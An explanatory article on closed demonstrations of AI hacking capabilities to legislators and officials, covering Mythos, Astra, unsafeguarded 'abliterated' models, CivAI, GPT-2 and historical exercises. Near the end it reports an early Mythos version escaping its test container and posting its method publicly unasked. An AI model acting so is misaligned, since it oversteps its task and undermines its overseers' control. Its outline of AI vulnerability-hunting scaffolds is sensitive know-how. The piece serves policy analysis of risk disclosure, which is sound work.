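# Showing outsiders what frontier AI models can do in offensive hacking

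## What a closed demonstration of AI hacking is

In a closed demonstration of AI hacking, an AI model finds flaws in software and uses them to break in while a chosen audience watches, live or on a recording. The audience may be legislators, government officials, or the people who run banks, hospitals and power grids. The public learns only what the viewers repeat. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, described one such demonstration in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a model named Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, and the model did both, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026).

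A closed demonstration of AI hacking is a type of capability demonstration, a staged run in which an AI model performs a dangerous task before an audience. Non-profits have held capability demonstrations of hacking, fraud and forged video.

### The vocabulary, on one login page

Suppose a small clinic keeps its patients' records behind a login page. The program behind the page should compare the password a visitor sends with the one on file, but its programmer overlooked the case where the form arrives with no password field. In that case, the program skips the comparison and lets the visitor in.

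That oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The flaw is a zero-day while the people who maintain the program do not know about it and so have not fixed it. After they publish a fix, it becomes an N-day, which still endangers every clinic that has not installed the update. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to crash, enter or control a system. In this case, the exploit could be a few lines of code that send the incomplete form.

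The clinic's attacker gets from flaw to exploit in one step, which is unusual. Well-defended software has more barriers behind the first, and an attacker often has to chain several vulnerabilities together to get through. Saying that a model found a vulnerability is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it broke in. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that they think an attacker would struggle to turn into a working exploit. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's greatest concern from its own tests was that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks.

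The login flaw also doesn't crash the program, so the many bug-hunting tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and wait for a crash would miss it. To recognise the flaw, someone has to know what a login page is for. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it did, but for flaws of this type they lacked the near-perfect automatic check they had for memory errors. A successful login likewise means little to people watching a demonstration until they know what the system was supposed to forbid.

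A language model on its own only produces text. To attack the clinic's page, it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold that starts a container, a sealed compartment on a computer with no connection to the internet, and puts the target program and its source code inside. The scaffold then gives the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to test for it, and repeats this until it reports either no flaw or a flaw with a working exploit. Many copies work in parallel on different files, and a final copy filters out the trivial findings. The audience therefore sees the work of a model and a scaffold together, and a better scaffold can make the same model look stronger.

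Safeguards, by contrast, limit what a model will do for a user, through refusal training, filters and monitoring. If someone asked a public chatbot to break into the clinic, the model might refuse, a separate program that screens requests and answers might block the exchange, and the provider might later review the account. Presenters can lower these safeguards for a demonstration, in which case the audience sees something an ordinary customer could not get. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, notes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its test results for the model Astra come from a special access programme for defenders and that the default product is set up differently.

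A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. A range for the clinic would contain the login page, a mock records database, staff computers and a backup server, so testers could see whether a model that got through the login page could reach the records.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. One might hold 200 login pages with known flaws, and a model's score would be the share it broke. Anyone can use these scores to compare models. However, once a model has completed every task, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that Mythos was the first model to do this on Cybench, a widely used benchmark. If the flaws are old, a model may also have seen the answers in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore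 turned to zero-days, because nobody can have published the solution to a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI had the same worry after Astra scored 100% on a public exploit benchmark, so it built a new one from 20 more recent flaws.

A capability demonstration usually has one or a few targets, which the presenter picks. In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic with a reputation as a sceptic of AI hacking claims, showed about 700 cybersecurity researchers in San Francisco how he had used Anthropic's AI to find and exploit a critical flaw in Ghost, a web-publishing program, and then another in the Linux operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. Such a demonstration shows that something happened at least once under stated conditions. Repeated tests are needed to measure how often it would happen again.

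In a briefing without a run, the audience hears what a model can do but does not see it done. Meserole's public testimony was one example. In April 2026 Anthropic was also briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks, on the risks and benefits of Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* mentions these talks but no live run. A briefing can convey far more information than a demonstration, including failure rates and costs, but listeners have to take the speaker's word for all of it.

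Hands-on access lets outsiders use the model themselves. The clinic's engineers would choose the tasks, test the model on their own login page, and see its failures as well as its successes. Anthropic gave selected companies this kind of access to Mythos for defensive work. Hands-on access is the most informative of the four for the people who get it, but unlike a demonstration, it also gives them the dangerous capability.

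### Who gives demonstrations, and who sees them

Developers have the newest models, so they can give the most striking demonstrations. They also stand to gain the most from impressing the audience, through sales, investment or influence over regulation.

Government testers and publicly backed research centres have other reasons to hold a demonstration. The UK AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges and tests models on them, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary channels to the developers. US agencies have also tested Mythos, which found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to an official cited in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A counterterrorism research centre helped organise a session where House members tried models without safeguards, according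 to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*.

Non-profits mostly show threats that can be demonstrated on a laptop. In February 2025, for example, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, hosted an exhibition for congressional staff. A team from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, demonstrated automated phone attacks that could trick people on a mass scale (MAIA, *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*).

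These demonstrations draw overlapping audiences. Legislators and their staff come to decide on laws, agency officials to decide on oversight, and infrastructure operators to decide what to repair first. Security researchers can judge the technical work better than any of these groups. Journalists sometimes play the victim. *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*, in the Hermiston Herald, describes a reporter's experience of a non-profit's staged attack.

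### GPT-2 and CivAI

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI released a much smaller version, a technical paper and sample texts, and called the arrangement an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

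Those samples worked much like a demonstration. OpenAI's staff had chosen them by hand, according to a footnote, and the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good one. It produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data. Readers could at least judge the samples for themselves, because they were written in ordinary English.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. By August 2019, four research organisations were studying the versions it had held back, an early case of outsiders getting hands-on access. OpenAI staff had also testified in Congress, and more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated the model. Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though one partner had found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

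Critics had objected from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about research "too dangerous to release", and KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation that OpenAI wanted publicity. The later absence of misuse is equally consistent with OpenAI having exaggerated the danger and with the slow release having given people time to prepare. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own report, treats the lack of misuse as one of several reasons for publishing the larger versions. The replications support a firmer conclusion, that withholding a model delays its spread by months if other groups can build the same thing.

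CivAI, the Civic AI Security Program, regularly stages demonstrations of AI crime. Technologists Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the non-profit in 2023. Its *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* covers phishing emails tailored to their victim, cloned voices that imitate a colleague, and large-scale searches of open source code for vulnerabilities. To prevent misuse, CivAI keeps these demonstrations off the public web and shows them on request to organisations it approves, a rule it already had in 2024. It has since given more than 100 briefings to civil society groups and government bodies. Pluribus News reported that at an event in Sacramento, the founders showed legislative staff simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and damaging news articles about the people they targeted.

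CivAI says it gives demonstrations because "seeing is believing", which is a good argument for its purpose. A staffer who watches a convincing email to their own boss being written in seconds learns something they would not have learned from a statistic. By CivAI's account, the threats it showed already existed, so a doubtful viewer could look for evidence elsewhere. Viewers of a demonstration of an unreleased model have far less outside evidence to check.

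### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered the model to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

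A month earlier, two days after his San Francisco talk, Carlini had written to colleagues, "I don’t think we should release Mythos yet". "Withheld" is slightly inexact, though, because Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. He also expected other developers to match the model within six to 18 months.

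Experts disagree about how far the model broke with the past. Cheng and colleagues call its exploit writing a step-change. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers support, told Congress that the new capabilities followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Meserole's evidence is about general programming scores and the discovery of flaws, while Anthropic's strongest claim is about turning flaws into attacks. In a letter reported by Associated Press, more than 100 security experts and executives later told the US government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Meserole also said that policymakers knew little about where AI hacking was heading. If he is right, a demonstration may startle its audience mostly because they had not been following the trend.

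OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for grading dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections they require. Under the framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It reaches Critical, the level above, if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, important real systems without human help, or invent and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a goal.

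OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI made Astra the first model it had placed at that level, based on benchmarks and on expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system. It still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

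Anthropic held back a model and OpenAI held back part of one, so outsiders could not try the capability that the companies were warning about. They also could not check most of the published findings. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found were still unfixed in April, so the team left out the details and conceded that this made some of its claims hard to verify. Officials still had to make decisions, and a closed session was one of the few ways to see anything first-hand.

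This raises three questions. Should a developer or tester show outsiders such a capability at all, when doing so can spread dangerous knowledge or serve as advertising? If the run succeeds, what does it prove about attacks on real systems? And what may anyone disclose afterwards, while the clinic's login page is still open to attack?

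## The demonstrations given in Washington in 2026

On 22 April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee typed questions into AI models that had no safeguards. On 23 April, committee staff heard classified briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 13 May, members watched Anthropic run Mythos live, which was the only demonstration of hacking in the three sessions. Politicians and journalists retold these events many times over the following months, and attributed some details to the wrong session.

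### Models without safeguards

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave the April session. It receives funding from the Department of Homeland Security. NCITE (2026) published its own account two days later and credited Politico with the news report. Two of its researchers, Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, led the workshop. Students and members of Congress stood together at laptops and asked the models about attacks, explosives and other violence. The models answered in detail, without the refusals that a mainstream chatbot would give.

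A sign at the event read "Jailbreaking AI in real-time", which is a little misleading. Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, but the models on the laptops didn't need jailbreaking because somebody had already altered them. NCITE distinguishes "uncensored" models, which are less likely to refuse a request, from "abliterated" ones, which don't refuse at all. Anyone can download these models for free and run them on their own computer, where no provider sees the questions. By September, NCITE (2026) put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000, up from none in 2023.

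Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He said it answered "in under three seconds" and suggested where to look for the victim. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were available off the shelf. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that members also saw how the models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Some members said afterwards that they felt a new urgency about regulating AI.

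The legislators had good evidence for part of what alarmed them. Free models that refuse nothing do exist, and a legislator who has typed the question into one needs no further proof. But seeing the answers doesn't establish that they would help a real attacker, because a fluent plan that arrives in seconds looks competent to someone who has never had to judge one. NCITE's account doesn't mention anyone checking that the plans would work or comparing them with search engine results.

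NCITE returned on 1 September with an all-day exhibition, this time for the whole of Congress. Seven laptop stations showed visitors how the models could radicalise users, propose targets, write propaganda and predict the outcome of an attack. Don Bacon, a Republican whose Nebraska district includes the university, had not known that abliterated models existed. Three congressional staffers got a step-by-step attack plan from one model, and one of them then asked it whether to go ahead. The model told them to do it, which a staffer called "a real wake-up call".

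That exchange is probably less revealing than it felt, because people alter these models to go along with whatever the user asks, and a staffer had just asked this one about an attack. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, still thought the experience was irreplaceable for a member of Congress. Like CivAI, he said that "seeing is believing".

Neither of NCITE's accounts describes a model breaking into a computer system. The sessions belong in this history because the same committee hosted them and reporters later confused one with a demonstration of Mythos.

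### The classified briefings

On 23 April, the day after the NCITE workshop, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings were separate and classified. They covered the companies' new models for cybersecurity work, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the implications of such models for critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

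OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic called its briefing part of its regular contact with congressional staff. Axios mentions no live demonstration at either session, so the available evidence suggests that the staff heard about the models without seeing them work.

Three weeks later, CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* mentioned "another recent closed briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI" for the committee. If CyberScoop meant the April meetings, it merged two separate staff briefings into one briefing for the committee. The error is harmless in itself, but a reader could easily conclude that legislators had questioned both companies together in April, which Axios does not report.

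### Mythos before the committee

Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos to the committee on Wednesday 13 May. CyberScoop, citing The Hill's original report, says that Logan Graham, who leads the company's model-testing team, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy staff, led the session. A committee aide said that members saw first-hand how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, the aide also said that it was one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos to Congress.

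Of the four members who lead the committee and its cybersecurity subcommittee, only Garbarino has said that he saw the demonstration. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, could not attend, and neither could Ogles, who chairs the subcommittee, or Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. All three had to rely on other people's descriptions. Ramirez's office said that staff would brief her.

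Much of the discussion was about policy rather than how Mythos finds flaws. Members asked how the United States could keep its lead in computing power and keep advanced chips out of China. They also asked which agencies were using Mythos and whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department was hindering its use. The department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some of the ways the department wanted to use Claude. CISA reportedly did not have full access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects classified networks, did. One attendee also recalled discussion of water systems and other services that have little money for security.

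Everything the public knows about the demonstration appears to come from about three people, none of whom has described the set-up. Government Executive and CyberScoop carry the same aide's statement almost word for word. Each also cites a second, unnamed person who called the meeting "productive" and gave a similar list of topics, and this may well be one person speaking to both outlets. The other public sources are a June press release, in which the committee reused some of the aide's phrases, and later remarks by Garbarino.

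The aide also concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models so they could find and patch flaws first. That may be right, but it was also convenient for a company whose model one federal department had blacklisted and another agency could not fully use.

### Garbarino and the emptied bank accounts

Six weeks later, Garbarino gave an interview to Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) includes excerpts. He said Anthropic's staff had told the model to "find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts", and that it did so, then found the same flaw and fixed it. Nobody had mentioned a bank in May, but the committee's background note to the interview refers to only one Mythos demonstration, the one that month, so he almost certainly meant that session.

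It is unclear whether "a bank" was a live institution, a copy of a real bank's software, or a mock-up that Anthropic had built for the occasion. There is no explanation in the excerpts from Garbarino's interview or in the committee's background note, and none of the press accounts discussed here identifies the target or calls it simulated. The committee cut the interview in several places, including just before the sentence about the bank, so Garbarino may have explained more than the committee printed.

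A simulation is by far the most likely explanation. Taking money from real customers in front of a congressional committee would have been extraordinary for a company, and someone would presumably have noticed the theft. Anthropic had also shown Congress a simulated attack before, in July 2025, when Kevin Troy, a member of its red team, presented one to a House roundtable. It was based on the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and targeted a detailed copy of the Equifax network that Anthropic had built with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The source for this account is Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), a machine-written summary whose publisher warns that it may contain errors, so it is only weak support for the inference.

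If the bank was a simulation, Garbarino's description does not make clear whether it was a faithful copy of a working bank or a mock-up with one planted flaw and no fraud checks. Emptying the accounts would be a far greater feat in the faithful copy, because Mythos would have had to get past the defences that real banks use.

Real banks were meanwhile running Mythos against their own systems. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), published on the day of the demonstration, cited people familiar with the work at some of the largest American lenders. They said the model was finding hundreds to thousands of weaknesses ranked low to moderate. Several said it was especially good at chaining minor weaknesses into a serious one. Banks were patching in days what had previously waited for weeks. The sources had reason to worry, but they described an enormous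 repair job, not anyone using the model to reach customers' money.

Later versions of Garbarino's account added some drama. The News International reported that he emerged "visibly shaken" from the demonstration, but it was quoting the Punchbowl interview, which he gave about six weeks later. It also reported that he called what he saw "scary". In the committee's excerpts, he uses that word for attackers shutting off a gas pipeline or changing the amount of chlorine in drinking water. The excerpts have many cuts, so he could easily have used it for the demonstration too.

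The committee was also selective in its release about the interview. It focused on the chairman's argument that defenders need models like Mythos, and included his view that AI development should not slow down. It left out his guess that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on, which other outlets printed. Someone who read only the release would think he was mainly arguing for better defences, while the headlines about the same interview made him seem frightened.

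### How the kidnapping plan became Anthropic's

The plainest error in the coverage also came from reporting on the Punchbowl interview. On 26 June, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) reported that Anthropic had demonstrated "far more nefarious uses" of its technology than draining bank accounts. But the evidence it quoted was Punchbowl's paraphrase of Garbarino, which said that "one unspecified model" had taken 30 seconds to produce a detailed plan to kidnap a lawmaker.

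Punchbowl had not named the model. Raw Story connected it to Anthropic, presumably because the rest of the interview was about Mythos. But according to NCITE, Garbarino asked one of the altered models the same question on 22 April, three weeks before Anthropic's demonstration. NCITE published its account within two days of the event and quoted him. The simpler explanation is that he talked about two sessions in one interview and Raw Story took them for one. He may have asked about kidnapping again in May and received an answer from Mythos, but nobody who attended has said so.

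The two versions also differ on speed. In April Garbarino said "under three seconds", and in June Punchbowl reported 30 seconds. He may have misremembered after two months, or Punchbowl may have misheard. Both figures could also be right, since a chatbot often starts to answer within a few seconds but takes much longer to finish a detailed plan. Neither is a measurement, so the figures are not a sound basis for comparing models.

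Getting the model wrong is a more serious error than getting the time wrong. Anthropic does not offer Claude for download, and it was limiting Mythos to selected organisations. If Mythos had written the plan, the company could have tightened its safeguards or withdrawn access. No company can impose safeguards on an altered model, or withdraw it, once thousands of people have it on their computers. A legislator who read only Raw Story would therefore take the problem to Anthropic, which could do nothing about the model Garbarino had used.

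### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and needed only hours to do it. The claim came from a conversation between the two men, not from a demonstration.

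Rudd had told Warner this in a private briefing about authorised testing, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The two men had been discussing the model for at least a month. Government Executive noted that by mid-May Warner had told Politico that Rudd had briefed him and the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos, though Warner gave no details then. Nothing suggests that Warner watched the tests, which Rudd's staff had presumably run.

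Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release. The next day the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5, a related model available to the public. The company said that it would have to suspend access for all customers to comply. The Economist then quoted Warner's line in an article about the ban. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts how social media users turned the line into "NSA confirms a breach", and how some people believed that Mythos had hacked the agency from outside.

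No such attack had occurred. The government was running a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weak points before an enemy does. The NSA had made no official statement.

Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, tried to correct the impression on 21 June. He said he had quoted Warner accurately, but he thought it "a mistake to read that literally" and regretted leaving out the caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Joshi knows the subject and his doubt is sensible, but it is still an inference, since he did not claim to have seen the results either.

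A few days later, a US official gave a second account, telling the Associated Press anonymously that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive classified systems within hours during a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official did not say the model had exploited them. In the example of the clinic's login page, identifying a vulnerability means noticing that the program accepts an incomplete form, and exploiting it means using that flaw to read the patients' records.

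The two accounts can be compared claim by claim:

| Claim | Warner, relaying Rudd | Unnamed official, to the Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Broke into systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
| How much it reached | Almost all classified systems | Highly sensitive systems, no share given |
| How long it took | Hours | Hours |

Warner and the official both said the work took hours, so the speed is the best-supported detail, though both may be repeating the same internal report. The only evidence for the break-ins is Warner's memory of what Rudd said. The official confirmed that a model found flaws but didn't say whether it also used them, which doesn't refute the break-ins.

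"Almost all" is the weakest part of the claim. Taken literally, it would mean that testers had tried Mythos against nearly every classified system the government has, and nobody has published even a rough count of the systems tested. Rudd may have meant almost all of the systems they tried, which could be a handful. The testers' starting point is also not public. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a team that starts inside one has skipped the problem of getting in, which is an outside attacker's first and perhaps hardest.

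According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. But readers of June's coverage could learn only that government testers had used Mythos on classified systems and that it had found flaws within hours. Anthropic had not disclosed the test's findings.

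## Whether to show the capability to outsiders at all

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can warn officials in a written briefing without demonstrating it. The argument for a demonstration depends on what it would add to the briefing, and much of the argument against it is the extra risk.

### What a briefing leaves out

Officials cannot judge a risk that only the developer knows about. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) objected that Anthropic alone was deciding which infrastructure to defend first, while the people its mistakes would harm had no say. They gave the company credit for holding the model back and letting software makers patch first.

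This is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for demonstrations. The developer usually picks the target and can rehearse, so officials still see only what it wants them to see. Schneier asked instead for independent audits, funded access for researchers and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. A developer could provide all of these without running the model in front of a legislator.

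A stronger reason to give a demonstration is that it can make people believe what they have read. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the same difficulty with secret weapons. A government can tell a rival that it knows how to switch off the rival's missiles, but the rival will probably think it is bluffing. Even on the government's own side, players in classified war games who lack the right clearance are told only that a secret weapon exists and will work, which one American war-gamer called "magic pixie dust". They learn little about how to plan with it. An official who reads that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks has about as little information.

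Asking for proof also protects the public. If officials acted on every alarming claim from an AI company, companies would gain as much from false claims as from true ones.

### People whom a demonstration does not move

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that demonstrations persuade everyone who needs persuading. He was writing about the risk that a future AI causes human extinction. A well-informed optimist who sees an AI do something alarming can look at the code and the training data, conclude that the behavior was unsurprising, and see no reason to worry more than before. Byrnes suspects that some of this is hindsight, because the optimist might not have predicted the result even though it will seem obvious afterward.

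More fundamentally, he argues that people can be wrongly relaxed about AI because they misjudge how algorithms behave or because they misjudge how people or institutions will behave. Demonstrating an algorithm helps only the first group. The same is true of hacking. A legislator may accept that a model can break into a bank and still believe that banks will patch in time, or that no company would release such a model without safeguards. Watching another break-in won't change either belief.

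One reader of Byrnes's essay answered that the failed demonstrations were just weak. The reader imagined a person who understands the chemistry and blueprints of a handgun but laughs at the idea that something so small could hurt anyone from a distance. Shooting an apple out of the person's hand would end the argument. Byrnes agreed that demonstrations would change some people's minds and were worth giving for that reason. But he said that if someone is sure managers or governments would never let a deadly AI run, nothing short of real deaths would prove them wrong.

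It helps to ask the audience beforehand what would change their minds. One sceptic in the same discussion named specific technical results that would have moved him, and said that watching an AI pursue a goal it had been given never would. A presenter who knew that could have chosen a different run or cancelled the session. Another suggestion was to have the audience agree in advance that a particular result would call for action. A committee member who has said "if it can do this to a copy of our own water company's network, I'll vote for the repair money" will find it harder to dismiss the result afterwards.

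Byrnes's objection is probably weaker in Washington than in a debate among specialists. If Garbarino's guess about how few of his colleagues understand AI is roughly right, most of Congress has no settled view that a demonstration would have to overcome.

### Eligible Receiver 97

In the 1990s the US government assessed the threat of hacking to the Pentagon with both a written report and a live exercise. In 1996 congressional auditors reported that outsiders might have attempted 250,000 intrusions into Defense Department computers in one year. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held a secret exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A team from the NSA played hackers working for a hostile state and attacked real military networks, using only tools that anyone could obtain. Most of the people defending those networks did not know that an exercise was under way. Within days the team had broken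 into systems at the Pentagon and at US Pacific Command. It left the power grid and the emergency telephone lines alone and only described what it could have done to them.

The exercise alarmed senior officials, and in December 1998 the department set up its first joint task force for defending its networks. This seems to favour showing over telling, but a real intrusion in February 1998 had pushed the department in the same direction. Intruders got into military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq until investigators traced the attack to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. It is therefore impossible to say how much the exercise would have achieved on its own.

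Eligible Receiver was also more convincing than most demonstrations for legislators can be. The officials who had to act were responsible for the networks the team broke into, so they could not dismiss the target as somebody else's problem. The team attacked live, defended systems, whereas the public still does not know what sort of "bank" Mythos attacked in May 2026.

### What defenders do with the warning

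Warning outsiders helps only if someone fixes vulnerable systems before attackers catch up. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* explains why delaying a release might help. For about 20 years, well-funded hackers could probably break into most systems, but they left many targets alone because skilled people are expensive and layered defences make the work tedious. A model that does the tedious part cheaply would expose those targets. Eventually, developers should be able to use such models to harden their software before attackers see it. Until they do so routinely, attackers have an advantage, and holding the model back gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic donated $100 million in credits so that selected organisations could use Mythos to audit their systems.

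The extra time comes from withholding the model and giving defenders access to it, and neither step requires a demonstration. A demonstration is more useful for people outside the programme, such as the manager of a small water company who would otherwise not pay for repairs, or a legislator who could fund them. Anthropic's programme helped these people least. Schneier noted that early access went to the makers of widely used software, while medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks run on programs that few outsiders know. He expected Mythos to be weaker on such programs by itself but dangerous when used by an attacker who understood them.

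Some defenders also doubt that they need to find more flaws. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security and a 25-year veteran of the industry, told Fortune (2026) that Mythos might find many problems but that finding them was not necessarily what mattered most. A clinic does not benefit from learning that its login page is faulty if it employs nobody who can install the update.

The Aurora test suggests that operators can be slow to respond even to dramatic evidence. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, working for the Department of Homeland Security, sent commands to the equipment that connected a diesel generator the size of a bus to the grid. The generator shook, smoked and destroyed itself. Many people in the industry had thought of hacking as a threat to data, and the test showed that it could also destroy machinery.

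The department at first kept the test from the public. In June the electricity industry's security centre advised operators to take protective measures. In September, journalists obtained a restricted video of the test and CNN broadcast it, leaving out some technical details at the department's request. Millions of people could now see the generator smoking, and Congress held hearings.

The industry's reliability body assured legislators that most utilities were acting. Federal regulators checked a sample in 2008 and found large differences in what the utilities had done, and legislators accused the body of misleading them. In 2010, more than three years after the test, the body issued a new alert about the same weakness. Secrecy contributed to the uneven response, because the restrictions on the technical information also kept it from some of the engineers who had to install the protection.

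Aurora therefore counts against the idea that alarm leads to repairs. The video persuaded plenty of people, but it did not pay for new equipment or give a regulator the power to require it. A broken generator also needs very little explanation, an advantage that most AI demonstrations lack.

### What a demonstration gives away

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards and idea hazards. The exact input that gets past the clinic's login page is a data hazard, because an attacker could copy it. The general idea that AI can find this type of flaw is an idea hazard, because it may be enough for a capable attacker even without the details. Merely proving that something is possible sometimes encourages others to try, as in Bostrom's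 example of the nuclear bomb.

An attention hazard can arise even when everyone already has the information. Attackers have many options and must search for the good ones, so a presenter who singles out clinics does some of that work for them. Bostrom adds that defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as the defenders get better at focusing on their worst weaknesses.

A presenter can reduce the data hazard by attacking a flaw that everyone has already patched, or by withholding the details and publishing a hash commitment so others can check them later. The idea and attention hazards are harder to avoid, because the session is meant to prove that an attack is possible and to make people care about it.

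How much that proof adds depends on what attackers already believe. By early 2026 they had good reason to think that AI would help them. Understanding AI mentions a Bloomberg report that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of Mexican taxpayer and voter records, and Amazon's announcement that Russian hackers had breached more than 600 firewalls with AI tools. When the House committee watched Mythos in May, the session was less risky than it would have been in March, because Anthropic had publicly announced the model in April and the general idea was no longer secret.

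The attention hazard may be more serious than it seems, because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has said where to look. According to Schneier, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. He took this as a sign that Mythos might not be very far ahead, but Aisle already knew where to look from the examples. Attackers with cheap models can get the same help with any flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere.

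Rival developers learn from such announcements too. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, competitors copied the key insights within months, according to Understanding AI. A rival can learn far less from a legislator's remark about an emptied bank account than from a released model, though the remark may still affect where the rival invests.

Details also leak in ways nobody planned. Fortune obtained a draft of the Mythos announcement weeks before it was made. In a test, an early version of Mythos was told to break out of its container. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security accidentally released about 840 pages on the Aurora test in response to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign of the same name.

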